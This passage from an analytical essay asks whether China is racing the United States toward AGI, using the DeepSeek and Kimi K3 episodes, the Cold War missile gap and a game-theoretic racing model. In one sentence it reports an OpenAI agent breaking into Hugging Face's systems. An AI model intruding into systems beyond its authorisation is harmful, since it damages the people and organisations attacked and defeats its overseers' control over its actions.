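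People probably misread the figure because they had nothing suitable to compare it with. American companies rarely reveal the cost of a single training run, but they do announce investment plans. Days before the market fell, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres had been announced, but V3's figure covered only one training run. Many people also took V3's cost to be the cost of R1, since DeepSeek had not yet said what R1 cost. That mistake mattered less, because the second stage of training turned out to add only about 5% to the cost.

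A fairer comparison makes DeepSeek look impressive but not extraordinary. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several times what V3 cost. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality fell about fourfold each year, and Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote. He also thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet, a difference equivalent to halving the training budget. By these estimates, V3 would have been on trend if it had cost an eighth as much as Sonnet. But the fourfold figure is a guess, and Amodei runs a competitor that keeps Sonnet's exact cost secret. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's training had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News. That would make the ratio to V3's cost nearer twenty, but he was talking about older models.

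The misreading recurred in a more extreme form when the *Nature* paper came out. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said under its headline that DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000. It mentioned only further down that this was in addition to about $6 million for V3.

### One model, several lessons

David Sacks used R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI and treated it as obvious that China would not have imposed similar rules, according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. But China already regulated its chatbots. R1 also can't have been a reason for the repeal, because Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, and OpenAI had built o1, the model that R1 matched, while the order was in force. R1 was evidence that a Chinese company had nearly caught up with an American one,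 but not that Biden's order had held the American company back.

Amodei concluded that controls on chips now mattered more than ever. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. A company could acquire tens of thousands through loopholes and smuggling, as he believed DeepSeek had, but a million would be very hard to hide. He therefore thought that China would have such AI too unless the United States enforced its controls, and that enforcement might leave only the United States and its allies with it, at least for a while.

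Others thought R1 proved the controls were failing. Two days after the crash, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

R1 could hardly have settled this argument, because it did not show what a strict and well-enforced ban could do. Nvidia was allowed to sell H800s to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek probably bought the chips for R1 legally, and the stricter ban was little more than a year old when R1 came out. American officials later told Reuters that DeepSeek also had "large volumes" of the forbidden H100, which Nvidia disputed. If the officials are right, the government had failed to enforce its rules; otherwise, the original rules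 were loose.

Most of these people were repeating advice they had given before. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". It ran the day after the inauguration, before the market reacted to R1. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, written after the crash, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. R1 seems to have given these people a vivid new example to cite, but it doesn't seem to have changed many minds about what to do.

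On the day of the crash, Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", but when a reporter asked him in February whether it threatened national security, he said no. He expected cheaper AI to benefit Americans and called it "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project, 2025).

*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1. American official documents treated Nvidia's chips as a leaky chokepoint, while users of the American forum Reddit wrote mostly about Nvidia's share price. Chinese state media described a failed blockade. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. In both countries, people online seemed less interested in national victory than their governments were. Forum users are not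 a representative sample of either public, and the paper reports only the dominant theme in each group, so this is much weaker evidence of public opinion than a good poll would be.

R1 justified a higher estimate of Chinese capability because it showed that a Chinese laboratory could reproduce an important American advance about four months after the first public version. Amodei warned that this might be unusually easy at the time, because the new kind of training was still cheap enough for several companies to afford. R1 added almost nothing to what was known about Chinese intentions. Liang had said six months earlier that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI, and he had paid for the work himself, so R1 was not a product of state policy. If anything, DeepSeek's decision to publish the model and the method is slight evidence against a plan to get ahead and stay ahead.

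### How Beijing treated DeepSeek afterwards

The Chinese government's behaviour after R1 is better evidence of its aims than R1 was. At first it gave recognition to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He had given only two media interviews before officials invited him to comment on government policy at a symposium. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes him sitting among grey-haired academics and the heads of state-owned companies. On February 17, 2025, he attended Xi's meeting with business leaders. The state news agency reported the remarks of six executives, including the founder of the robot maker Unitree but not Liang, according to a second Fortune article (2025).

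Chinese authorities soon told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025). Those who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and, on their return, say whom they had met. Officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets about China's progress, and that the United States might have an executive detained and use that person in negotiations, as they thought it had done with a Huawei executive arrested in Canada.

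By May 2026, China had extended passport controls from DeepSeek to researchers at other private companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. A few weeks earlier, the state planning agency and other bodies had told Moonshot, ByteDance and the AI developer StepFun not to accept American investment without permission. The government had also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents.

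Beijing evidently came to see its best AI companies as national assets that the United States might take or damage. This gives some support to the response claim, since two of Beijing's motives, the fear of detentions and the fear of American buyers, concern what Americans might do. It is weaker evidence for the claim about aim. Keeping researchers at home protects an industry whether its owners want AGI or profitable software. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would also have had reason to give its laboratories more chips and money, but Beijing made it harder for Moonshot to raise funds.

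### A quiet April and a loud July

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, and investors hardly reacted. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4% that day (Weijin, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*), though OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 that day, so the rise did not reflect V4 alone. Analysts interviewed by Baptista for Reuters thought investors had grown used to cheap and efficient Chinese models. The shock of 2025 had depended on very high valuations for American technology companies, a widespread belief that a few of them would stay dominant, and an unexpectedly strong result from a company few investors knew. V4 also did not clearly beat its Chinese rivals.

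Yet V4 may matter more than R1 did for China's long-term position. DeepSeek had adapted it to run best on Huawei's chips, and *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that it has Huawei's "full support". If Chinese chips are good enough for Chinese developers, the United States loses its main means of slowing them. Adapting the model to Huawei's chips was an advance in capability, and it also suggests that DeepSeek wants to depend less on American suppliers. A company in a race would want that, but so would one that only feared the next round of export controls.

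Less than three months later, Americans reacted to Kimi K3 as if V4 had never been released. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes surprise in the capital that the American lead had apparently shrunk from months to weeks. An analyst at the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." One market analyst estimated that the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by $314 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). Neither company's shares were traded on a stock exchange, so this figure is much less certain than the one for Nvidia's loss in 2025.

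After R1, in 2025, investors worried that cheap models would hurt chip companies. After K3, the companies most obviously at risk were the American developers, which might have to charge less. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that some analysts still expected demand for computing power to grow, although the launch had revived doubts about America's enormous spending on it. K3 wasn't especially cheap by Chinese standards. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) gives a price of roughly $12 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), close to that of Anthropic's mid-priced models.

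DeepSeek V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months, roughly what American officials expected. Kimi K3 surprised them by topping a coding ranking on its first day, but careful estimates soon put it about five months behind in general ability, only a few months closer than V4. The American reaction therefore reflected how much K3 differed from expectations more than how far China had advanced.

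### What people made of K3

*Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within a day, people were using K3 to support different policies. Sacks said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation, much as he had after R1. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, questioned why American companies were spending $1 trillion when China spent so much less, and called for a congressional investigation.

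A White House official soon accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, but the head of Nvidia disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). According to later reporting, Moonshot had relied on Nvidia chips outside China. This fits part of the accusation, but renting such chips was largely legal at the time.

The fiercest argument was about whether to ban Chinese open-weight models. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) explains that many companies preferred them to more powerful but more expensive American models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, also links the concern in Washington to the models' growing use abroad. A commentary carried by ChinaTechNews, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), argued that a ban would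 mostly handicap American researchers, because developers elsewhere would keep using the models. It added that Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems that July.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that treats open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make the rest of the world dependent on Chinese AI. The chairmen compare the models to the cheap telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE that American carriers bought and later had to remove at great public expense. The report is one of the few official attempts to infer China's aims from the models its companies release, but the aim it describes is commercial and political influence rather than AGI.

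The evidence for a single state strategy is also mixed. Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models in the same month that Moonshot released K3's weights. Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish K3, because an open model attracts users who might never try an unfamiliar Chinese service. K3 made it clearer that China was close behind the United States, at least in some skills. As evidence of aims, it mostly showed that Moonshot wanted customers and wanted to be near the frontier.

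### Whether the alarm makes a race more likely

Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps to produce one, because officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, which the other country then treats as proof that the race is real. Their clearest example is export controls, which led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China. DeepSeek did well with that chip, and American officials took this as a reason for more controls. Chinese state media took the same controls as proof that the United States wanted to strangle Chinese industry, and concluded that China must innovate on its own.

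Parts of this cycle are documented. Beijing restricted its researchers' travel after R1, and the United States closed the loophole for rented chips four months after K3. Each government could point to the other's actions, but the American rule had other causes too, including leaks about a company under investigation.

The effect on spending is harder to establish. American companies invested far more in data centres after R1, but the $500 billion plan came before the crash, and Amodei gave a reason why they would have kept spending without a Chinese rival. When a company finds a cheaper way to train models, it usually trains a better model for the same money, because better models are worth so much. The American companies were also competing with each other. Chinese models may have added some urgency, but showing how much would require evidence from inside those companies.

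Alarm can also lead governments to talk. In September, two months after K3's release, Trump received Xi in Washington, and they were due to continue discussing AI in Shenzhen in November. That same month, Amodei, the head of a leading American company, proposed his slowdown despite the shock of K3.

However, it may have made the idea less persuasive. Axios wrote that tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories just as China was speeding up. Amodei himself thinks democracies should slow down on their own only as much as their lead allows. The lead of a few weeks reported in the July headlines would leave almost no time for a pause, while the lead of about five months estimated later would leave time for several months of safety work.

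## Whether the race claim resembles the Cold War missile gap

Americans who called DeepSeek's R1 a "Sputnik moment" meant that the United States should wake up and compete. People who doubt the race premise often point to what happened next. Within weeks of Sputnik, American experts were warning that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and politicians attacked the government for years over this "missile gap". Then the United States got good photographs of the Soviet launch sites and found that the Soviet Union was well behind. The missile gap is now a standard example of threat inflation, presenting a rival as more dangerous than the evidence warrants. Some people do this deliberately, but honest people can also do it by guessing high whenever they are unsure.

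### From Sputnik to the estimate of September 1961

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from Russia to the United States in about half an hour. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In November 1957, a panel appointed by President Eisenhower finished the secret Gaither Report, which warned of a coming Soviet lead in missiles, and newspapers soon discussed it. The United States first tested an ICBM successfully in November 1958.

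American nuclear strategy depended mainly on bombers, and a few hundred Soviet missiles might have destroyed most of them on the ground. The Soviet Union could then have attacked without much fear of retaliation, or used the threat to get its way. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) tells this story largely from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force. Ellsberg recalled that in the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg, then in his late twenties, turned down RAND's generous retirement plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

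Senator John F. Kennedy first spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958, according to CHISE's *Missile gap*, and made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop cited classified intelligence for a forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 for the United States.

The secret forecasts were lower than Alsop's, and the agencies disagreed widely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list how many Soviet ICBMs each agency had predicted in 1960.

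| Agency | Forecast for mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

In June 1961 the agencies' joint estimate was 50 to 100 operational launchers. By early September, a memo that the State Department later published described this as "probably too high". Later that month, a new joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, lowered the range to between 10 and 25. Air Force intelligence dissented and still put the number at about 50. Much of the new evidence came from CORONA, the first American spy satellites, though most of the evidence is blacked out in the public version.

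Even 10 was too many, since the Soviets had only four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Ellsberg put the American force at about forty. Belfield follows Ellsberg in saying the June 1961 estimate had already counted exactly four, but the declassified documents contradict this. The agencies reduced their overestimate in stages but never quite eliminated it.

### Why the forecasts were so high

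The joint estimate of August 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, acknowledges that the agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were making ICBMs and, apart from the test range, couldn't positively identify a single operational launch site. So they reasoned partly from what a Soviet planner would want. They calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple the American bomber bases, but the answer changed so much with the assumptions that they couldn't rely on it. They then sketched three possible building programmes, and each agency chose the one it found most likely. The Soviet Union had the factories to build hundreds of missiles and strong reasons to want them, and most agencies concluded that it was building them.

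The Army's intelligence chief objected that analysts' failure to find launch sites was evidence against a large missile force, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force argued that the missiles were in places American spy planes hadn't photographed. This was possible, since the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union. But LeMay could have defended almost any number of missiles that way as long as some of the country remained unphotographed.

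The agencies also had budgets to protect. The Air Force flew the bombers and would operate the new ICBMs, so high estimates of Soviet forces strengthened its case for more of both. Its estimates were consistently the highest, while those of the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, were the lowest. John D. Gresham writes for the Warfare History Network that until the late 1950s the armed services' opinions often outweighed the CIA's more scholarly work.

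Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev made things worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". But the first Soviet ICBM, though powerful and reliable, was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies inferred that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model.

They still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable, and a later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the number at 205 to 235 by mid-1964. By that estimate, the Army and Navy's forecast of 200 for mid-1963 was only about a year early. Ellsberg went further, reasoning from the four missiles that the Soviets had passed up their only real chance to disarm the United States. He therefore no longer believed they were seeking to conquer the world as Hitler had. Both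 conclusions could be right, since a government can want a large missile force without being desperate to build it quickly.

The September estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe. The talk of a missile gap left out this threat.

It is harder to say whether Kennedy was lying. War on the Rocks describes the gap as "a bald fiction", and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that he consistently misdescribed the trend. Day rejects the common excuse that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he became president. But in August 1960 the CIA was still forecasting 150 Soviet ICBMs within a year, so a well-briefed candidate could have believed in the gap.

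### What the mistake cost

The United States hurried to build ICBMs. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), this brought forward today's situation, in which a president warned of a nuclear attack would have just minutes to choose a response. Belfield guesses that the missile gap scare brought the American missile force forward by about five years. That seems high, because Eisenhower had made the ICBM a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik.

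Belfield acknowledges that the United States did not slow its build-up in the early 1960s after learning the truth about the missile gap, and it eventually deployed more than a thousand ICBMs. Work on the atomic bomb had also continued after the fear behind it proved unfounded. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist who left for that reason.

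The episode may also have done diplomatic harm. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was ahead, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and helped bring about both the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The link to the test is weak, because Khrushchev had announced it before Gilpatric spoke. The link to the crisis is more plausible, since historians often name Soviet inferiority in long-range missiles as one reason Khrushchev sent shorter-range ones to Cuba.

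Some of the reaction to Sputnik was useful, including the creation of NASA and a law that paid for science education. The Arms Control Association's article accepts that the Gaither Report and the 1959 Senate hearings led in one sense to a "necessary and overdue adjustment".

### The "AGI gap"

Belfield's essay is a warning to people who worry about AI risk. He fears that they will one day perceive an "AGI gap" (at least a 10% chance that a dangerous rival will reach AGI first) and support an American sprint. He defines a sprint as spending about 0.4% of GDP a year (about $84 billion when he wrote), the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. If the rival turned out not to be racing, the sprint would only have brought AGI sooner, with its safety problems unsolved. He was struck by how much the AI risk community he knew resembled the RAND of the 1950s, which was full of clever young people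 working seventy-hour weeks to save the world.

The Bulletin's article applies the same history to warnings of an "AI gap" with China. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists AI among the supposed gaps with China, alongside hypersonic missiles and microelectronics. Its title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general worries that the Soviets will have more mine shafts to shelter in after a nuclear war. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also supports the missile gap comparison.

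Belfield accepts that a rival may be racing, but he asks people to be highly confident of it before they start a sprint themselves. He suggests watching where the computing power goes, what governments spend and whether leading researchers "go dark" and stop publishing. By these measures, China doesn't appear to be sprinting. Its chips remain scattered and its best laboratories still publish, though the government has begun to restrict their researchers' travel.

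Readers of Belfield's essay complained that he had chosen cases that suited him. Belfield himself mentions a counterexample, the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. They tested one in 1949, four years after the first American test. He replied that he was not claiming that people usually overestimate their rivals, only reminding them that it can happen. The history is therefore a good reason to look for evidence about China, but it does not show how likely the race premise is to be false.

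Another reader accused Belfield of hindsight, because in 1939 nobody could be sure that Hitler would not get a bomb. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, but objected that hardly anyone stopped when the evidence changed.

Another of his examples shows that an authoritarian government can make the same mistake. After the United States gave up biological weapons and signed a treaty banning them in 1972, the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Chinese leaders could likewise decide that the United States is about to win a decisive race, and start racing too.

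### Where the two cases are alike

Arguments that China is racing often resemble the reasoning behind the missile gap. In 1960, U.S. intelligence agencies inferred a Soviet missile buildup from Soviet factories and incentives. Aschenbrenner, for example, similarly recommends assuming an all-out Chinese effort because China could build quickly and would gain a great deal, not because he knows what its leaders intend.

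LeMay's argument also has a counterpart in the AI debate. When nobody can find a Chinese AGI programme, some people reply that it must be secret, and they could say the same however long the search went on. The Army's objection applies here too, at least to a programme so big that satellite images or chip suppliers would reveal it.

Progress is hard to measure in both cases. The Bulletin's article cites a warning from Missy Cummings, an AI expert, that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to waste money imitating it. Rendall and colleagues think AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current assessments of its abilities are often wrong. But Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe that his country was ahead, whereas Beijing now mostly says that it wants cooperation and isn't in a race, although Chinese developers do publish flattering test results. If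 China's leaders are misleading anyone about their aims, they are probably understating them.

### Where they differ

In 1960 the Soviet missiles were in closed military areas, and only a few Americans with security clearances could see the limited evidence about them. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it. CAISI was therefore able to show that DeepSeek V4 was further behind than its developer's results suggested, and independent analysts reached similar estimates for other Chinese models. If an American official exaggerated the abilities of such a model, people outside the government could soon find out.

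These tests cover only the models that Chinese companies release. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out that China also has unreleased models, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. The tests also provide little evidence of what China wants. In 1961 a single count of Soviet missiles was evidence of both capability and intent, since four missiles were too few to disarm the United States and fewer than a crash effort to do so would have produced. The nearest equivalent for AI is a count of chips and their locations. Satellites can help again, as when Epoch AI used them to assess Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, but they can't show who is using the chips or for what.

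The missile gap was also a claim that the United States was behind, or soon would be, whereas most people who talk about an AI race say that the United States is ahead and must stay there. The photographs of 1961 showed that the Soviet lead people had feared was actually an American lead of about ten to one. Learning that the United States leads in AI would surprise no one, because even the people raising the alarm put China several months behind. Eric Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would be ahead by 2025 does resemble the forecasts of the 1950s. It was wrong, though by much less than Alsop's.

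An American lead doesn't refute the race premise, because a small lead can still be frightening if the prize is large enough. Given that lead, if people are inflating the Chinese threat, they are probably exaggerating how badly China wants to be first or what it would gain. Both are harder to check than a number of missiles.

Americans have also underestimated Chinese AI, as their surprise at Kimi K3 showed. The sceptics have sometimes been too reassuring. In July 2022 the Bulletin's article answered the "frothier warnings" about an AI gap by pointing to American dominance in chips, research and talent. Two and a half years later, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model within months of its release. The United States still led in chips, but that had protected its lead in AI less than a reader of the article might have expected.

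Underestimating a rival may lead to overestimating it, and vice versa. Few Americans expected the Soviet Union to launch the first satellite, and the shock made the later forecasts of hundreds of missiles easier to believe. Something similar seems to have happened after R1 and K3, when people used their real surprise at Chinese laboratories' abilities to argue about the Chinese government's plans.

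The money also comes from different places. Only governments bought ICBMs, so in principle a better estimate could have led the American government to buy fewer. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than seven times what Belfield would count as a sprint. They expect customers to pay for it, so most of that spending would probably continue without a Chinese threat.

### How companies use the China argument

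The American technology industry is the obvious counterpart to the Air Force in the missile gap story. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examined the industry's part in the AI race story in *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 study whose subtitle calls technology companies and investors "power brokers". The study describes companies citing China to seek public money, resist regulation and shape the rules on chip exports. Much of Lu's article in Transformer comes from this study.

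The closest parallel to the missile gap is OpenAI's 2017 pitch for government money, which relied on Sam Altman's claim that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". Like LeMay's missiles, the project supposedly existed but had not been seen. Altman may have believed in it, because China announced its plan to lead the world in AI that year, but nobody has produced evidence of the project since.

Defence contractors made a similar case more successfully. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. That would be wrong as a description of total investment today, since the United States spends more. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8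 billion in 2024.

By 2018, companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation. That year, Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win the Chinese government's favour.

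The campaign against SB 1047, California's safety-testing bill, followed the same pattern in 2024, when a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz asked Californians to contact their legislators. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

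Companies use the race argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States should stay ahead by refusing to sell China advanced chips, and Nvidia says it should do so by selling them. At least one of them must be wrong about what competition with China requires. Each recommendation also suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

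These cases show that companies often bring up China when it helps them. It is less clear how much difference mentioning China made. The Pentagon might have bought Palantir's software anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the main reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Samm Sacks of New America told Lu that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is one person's impression, although she knows the city well.

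### What an interest shows

If a company would call China a threat whether or not it was one, hearing the company say so provides almost no information. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing, and that an American AI company would announce a race with 95% probability if there were one and 90% if there weren't. The announcement should then raise that person's estimate only to about 31%. A company's interest makes its statement weak evidence for the claim, but not evidence against it.

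The interest is still a good reason to check the claim. A company that profits from a belief has less reason to look for its own mistakes, and it can pay to have the belief repeated until it seems like common knowledge. Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Tang Jie's warning, soon after his company Zhipu went public, that the gap with the United States might be widening.

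Critics of the race claim have interests too. People who want AI companies to slow down or accept more regulation can make their case more easily if China isn't racing. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer. Transformer discloses the funding and Hashim's role.

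However, the money doesn't predict the conclusions very well, because Open Philanthropy has supported both people who helped build the policy of containing China and people who think the policy rests on a misunderstanding. According to Lu, it funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two institutions that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on export controls. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic.

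Believers in the race also attack their opponents' motives. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like him were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Beijing might well be pleased if Americans regulated AI more strictly, but that isn't evidence for or against Sanders's position.

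In 1960 the Army and Navy had as much reason to give low estimates of Soviet missiles as the Air Force had to give high ones, because money for Air Force missiles might otherwise have gone to them. Their estimates were also much closer to the truth. Anyone who dismissed all three services as biased would have been left with the CIA, whose estimates were nearly as far off as the Air Force's even though it had no missile program of its own to promote.

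## What the risk argument loses if China is not racing

People who discuss AI safety with Thompson often give him a four-step argument. The United States must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control. It can't slow down unless China does. China won't slow down. Therefore the United States can't either. The race premise supports only the second and third steps. The first step, that advanced AI is dangerous and takes time to make safe, would be just as true if China had no AI industry. But if China isn't racing, the United States has less reason to hurry. How much less depends on which of the four claims in the race premise is false.

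### The lead divided by the enmity

A simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) helps to separate the claims. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team whose capability minus safety level is highest finishes first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

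Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Staying behind is at least as good when

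s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying ahead, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4, and therefore a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with one just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

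Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity affects this calculation, because the follower decides whether to overtake. If the United States leads, its safety level depends on how much China would mind an American victory, not on how much Americans would mind a Chinese one.

The model leaves out a great deal. It has one finish line, and nobody can catch up after it. The teams choose once, can't copy or spy on each other and can't sign a treaty. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. The units are also abstract. With a lead of 0.2, the leader stays in front as long as its safety level is less than 0.2 above its rival's. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of five months into that unit, so the model can show whether each claim raises or lowers the risk, but it can't be used to estimate how dangerous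 the present competition is.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities and about 42% if both teams know both. Published estimates of the gap between China and the United States might therefore make a close race more dangerous, though they could also reassure a country that is well ahead.

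### Taking away one claim at a time

The argument for hurrying is much weaker if China has little wish to be first. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety once the follower's enmity falls to 0.2, so China would not have to be indifferent to an American victory for the argument to weaken.

But the danger of war could remain even if the aim claim is false. A government with no AGI project of its own might still object strongly if it thought the United States was about to dominate it. The evidence that China has not pooled its chips or started a crash programme suggests that it isn't trying to win, but we can infer much less from it about how China would react to losing. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that this would happen over AI, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as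 science fiction and partly because both countries have nuclear weapons. Still, China would have more reason to sabotage an American project if it had no hope of catching up than if it had a good project of its own.

If China is far behind, the pressure disappears regardless of what China wants. A lead of 1 allows complete safety even against a follower with an enmity of 1. But the leader has to know it is that far ahead, and the surprise at Kimi K3 showed how unsure Americans were of the size of their lead.

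The response claim is less straightforward. If Chinese developers ignore the United States, that is reassuring only if they are careful for reasons of their own. Suppose they keep their safety level at 0.5 whatever happens. With a lead of 0.2, American developers can then raise their own level to almost 0.7 and still finish first, which is better than the 0.4 possible against a follower that reacts to them. But if Chinese developers take no precautions at all, the limit is 0.2.

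Without a prize, a country loses little by coming second, so enmity should be low on both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two of Rendall's co-authors, include a prize in their definition of a race in an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*. They point out that there is no race for GDP, because no level of GDP ends the contest. If AI is similar, a country that falls behind can catch up later and has no reason to gamble on an unsafe system. Companies would still hurry to win customers, but a government could slow them down without risking its independence.

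### American companies without China

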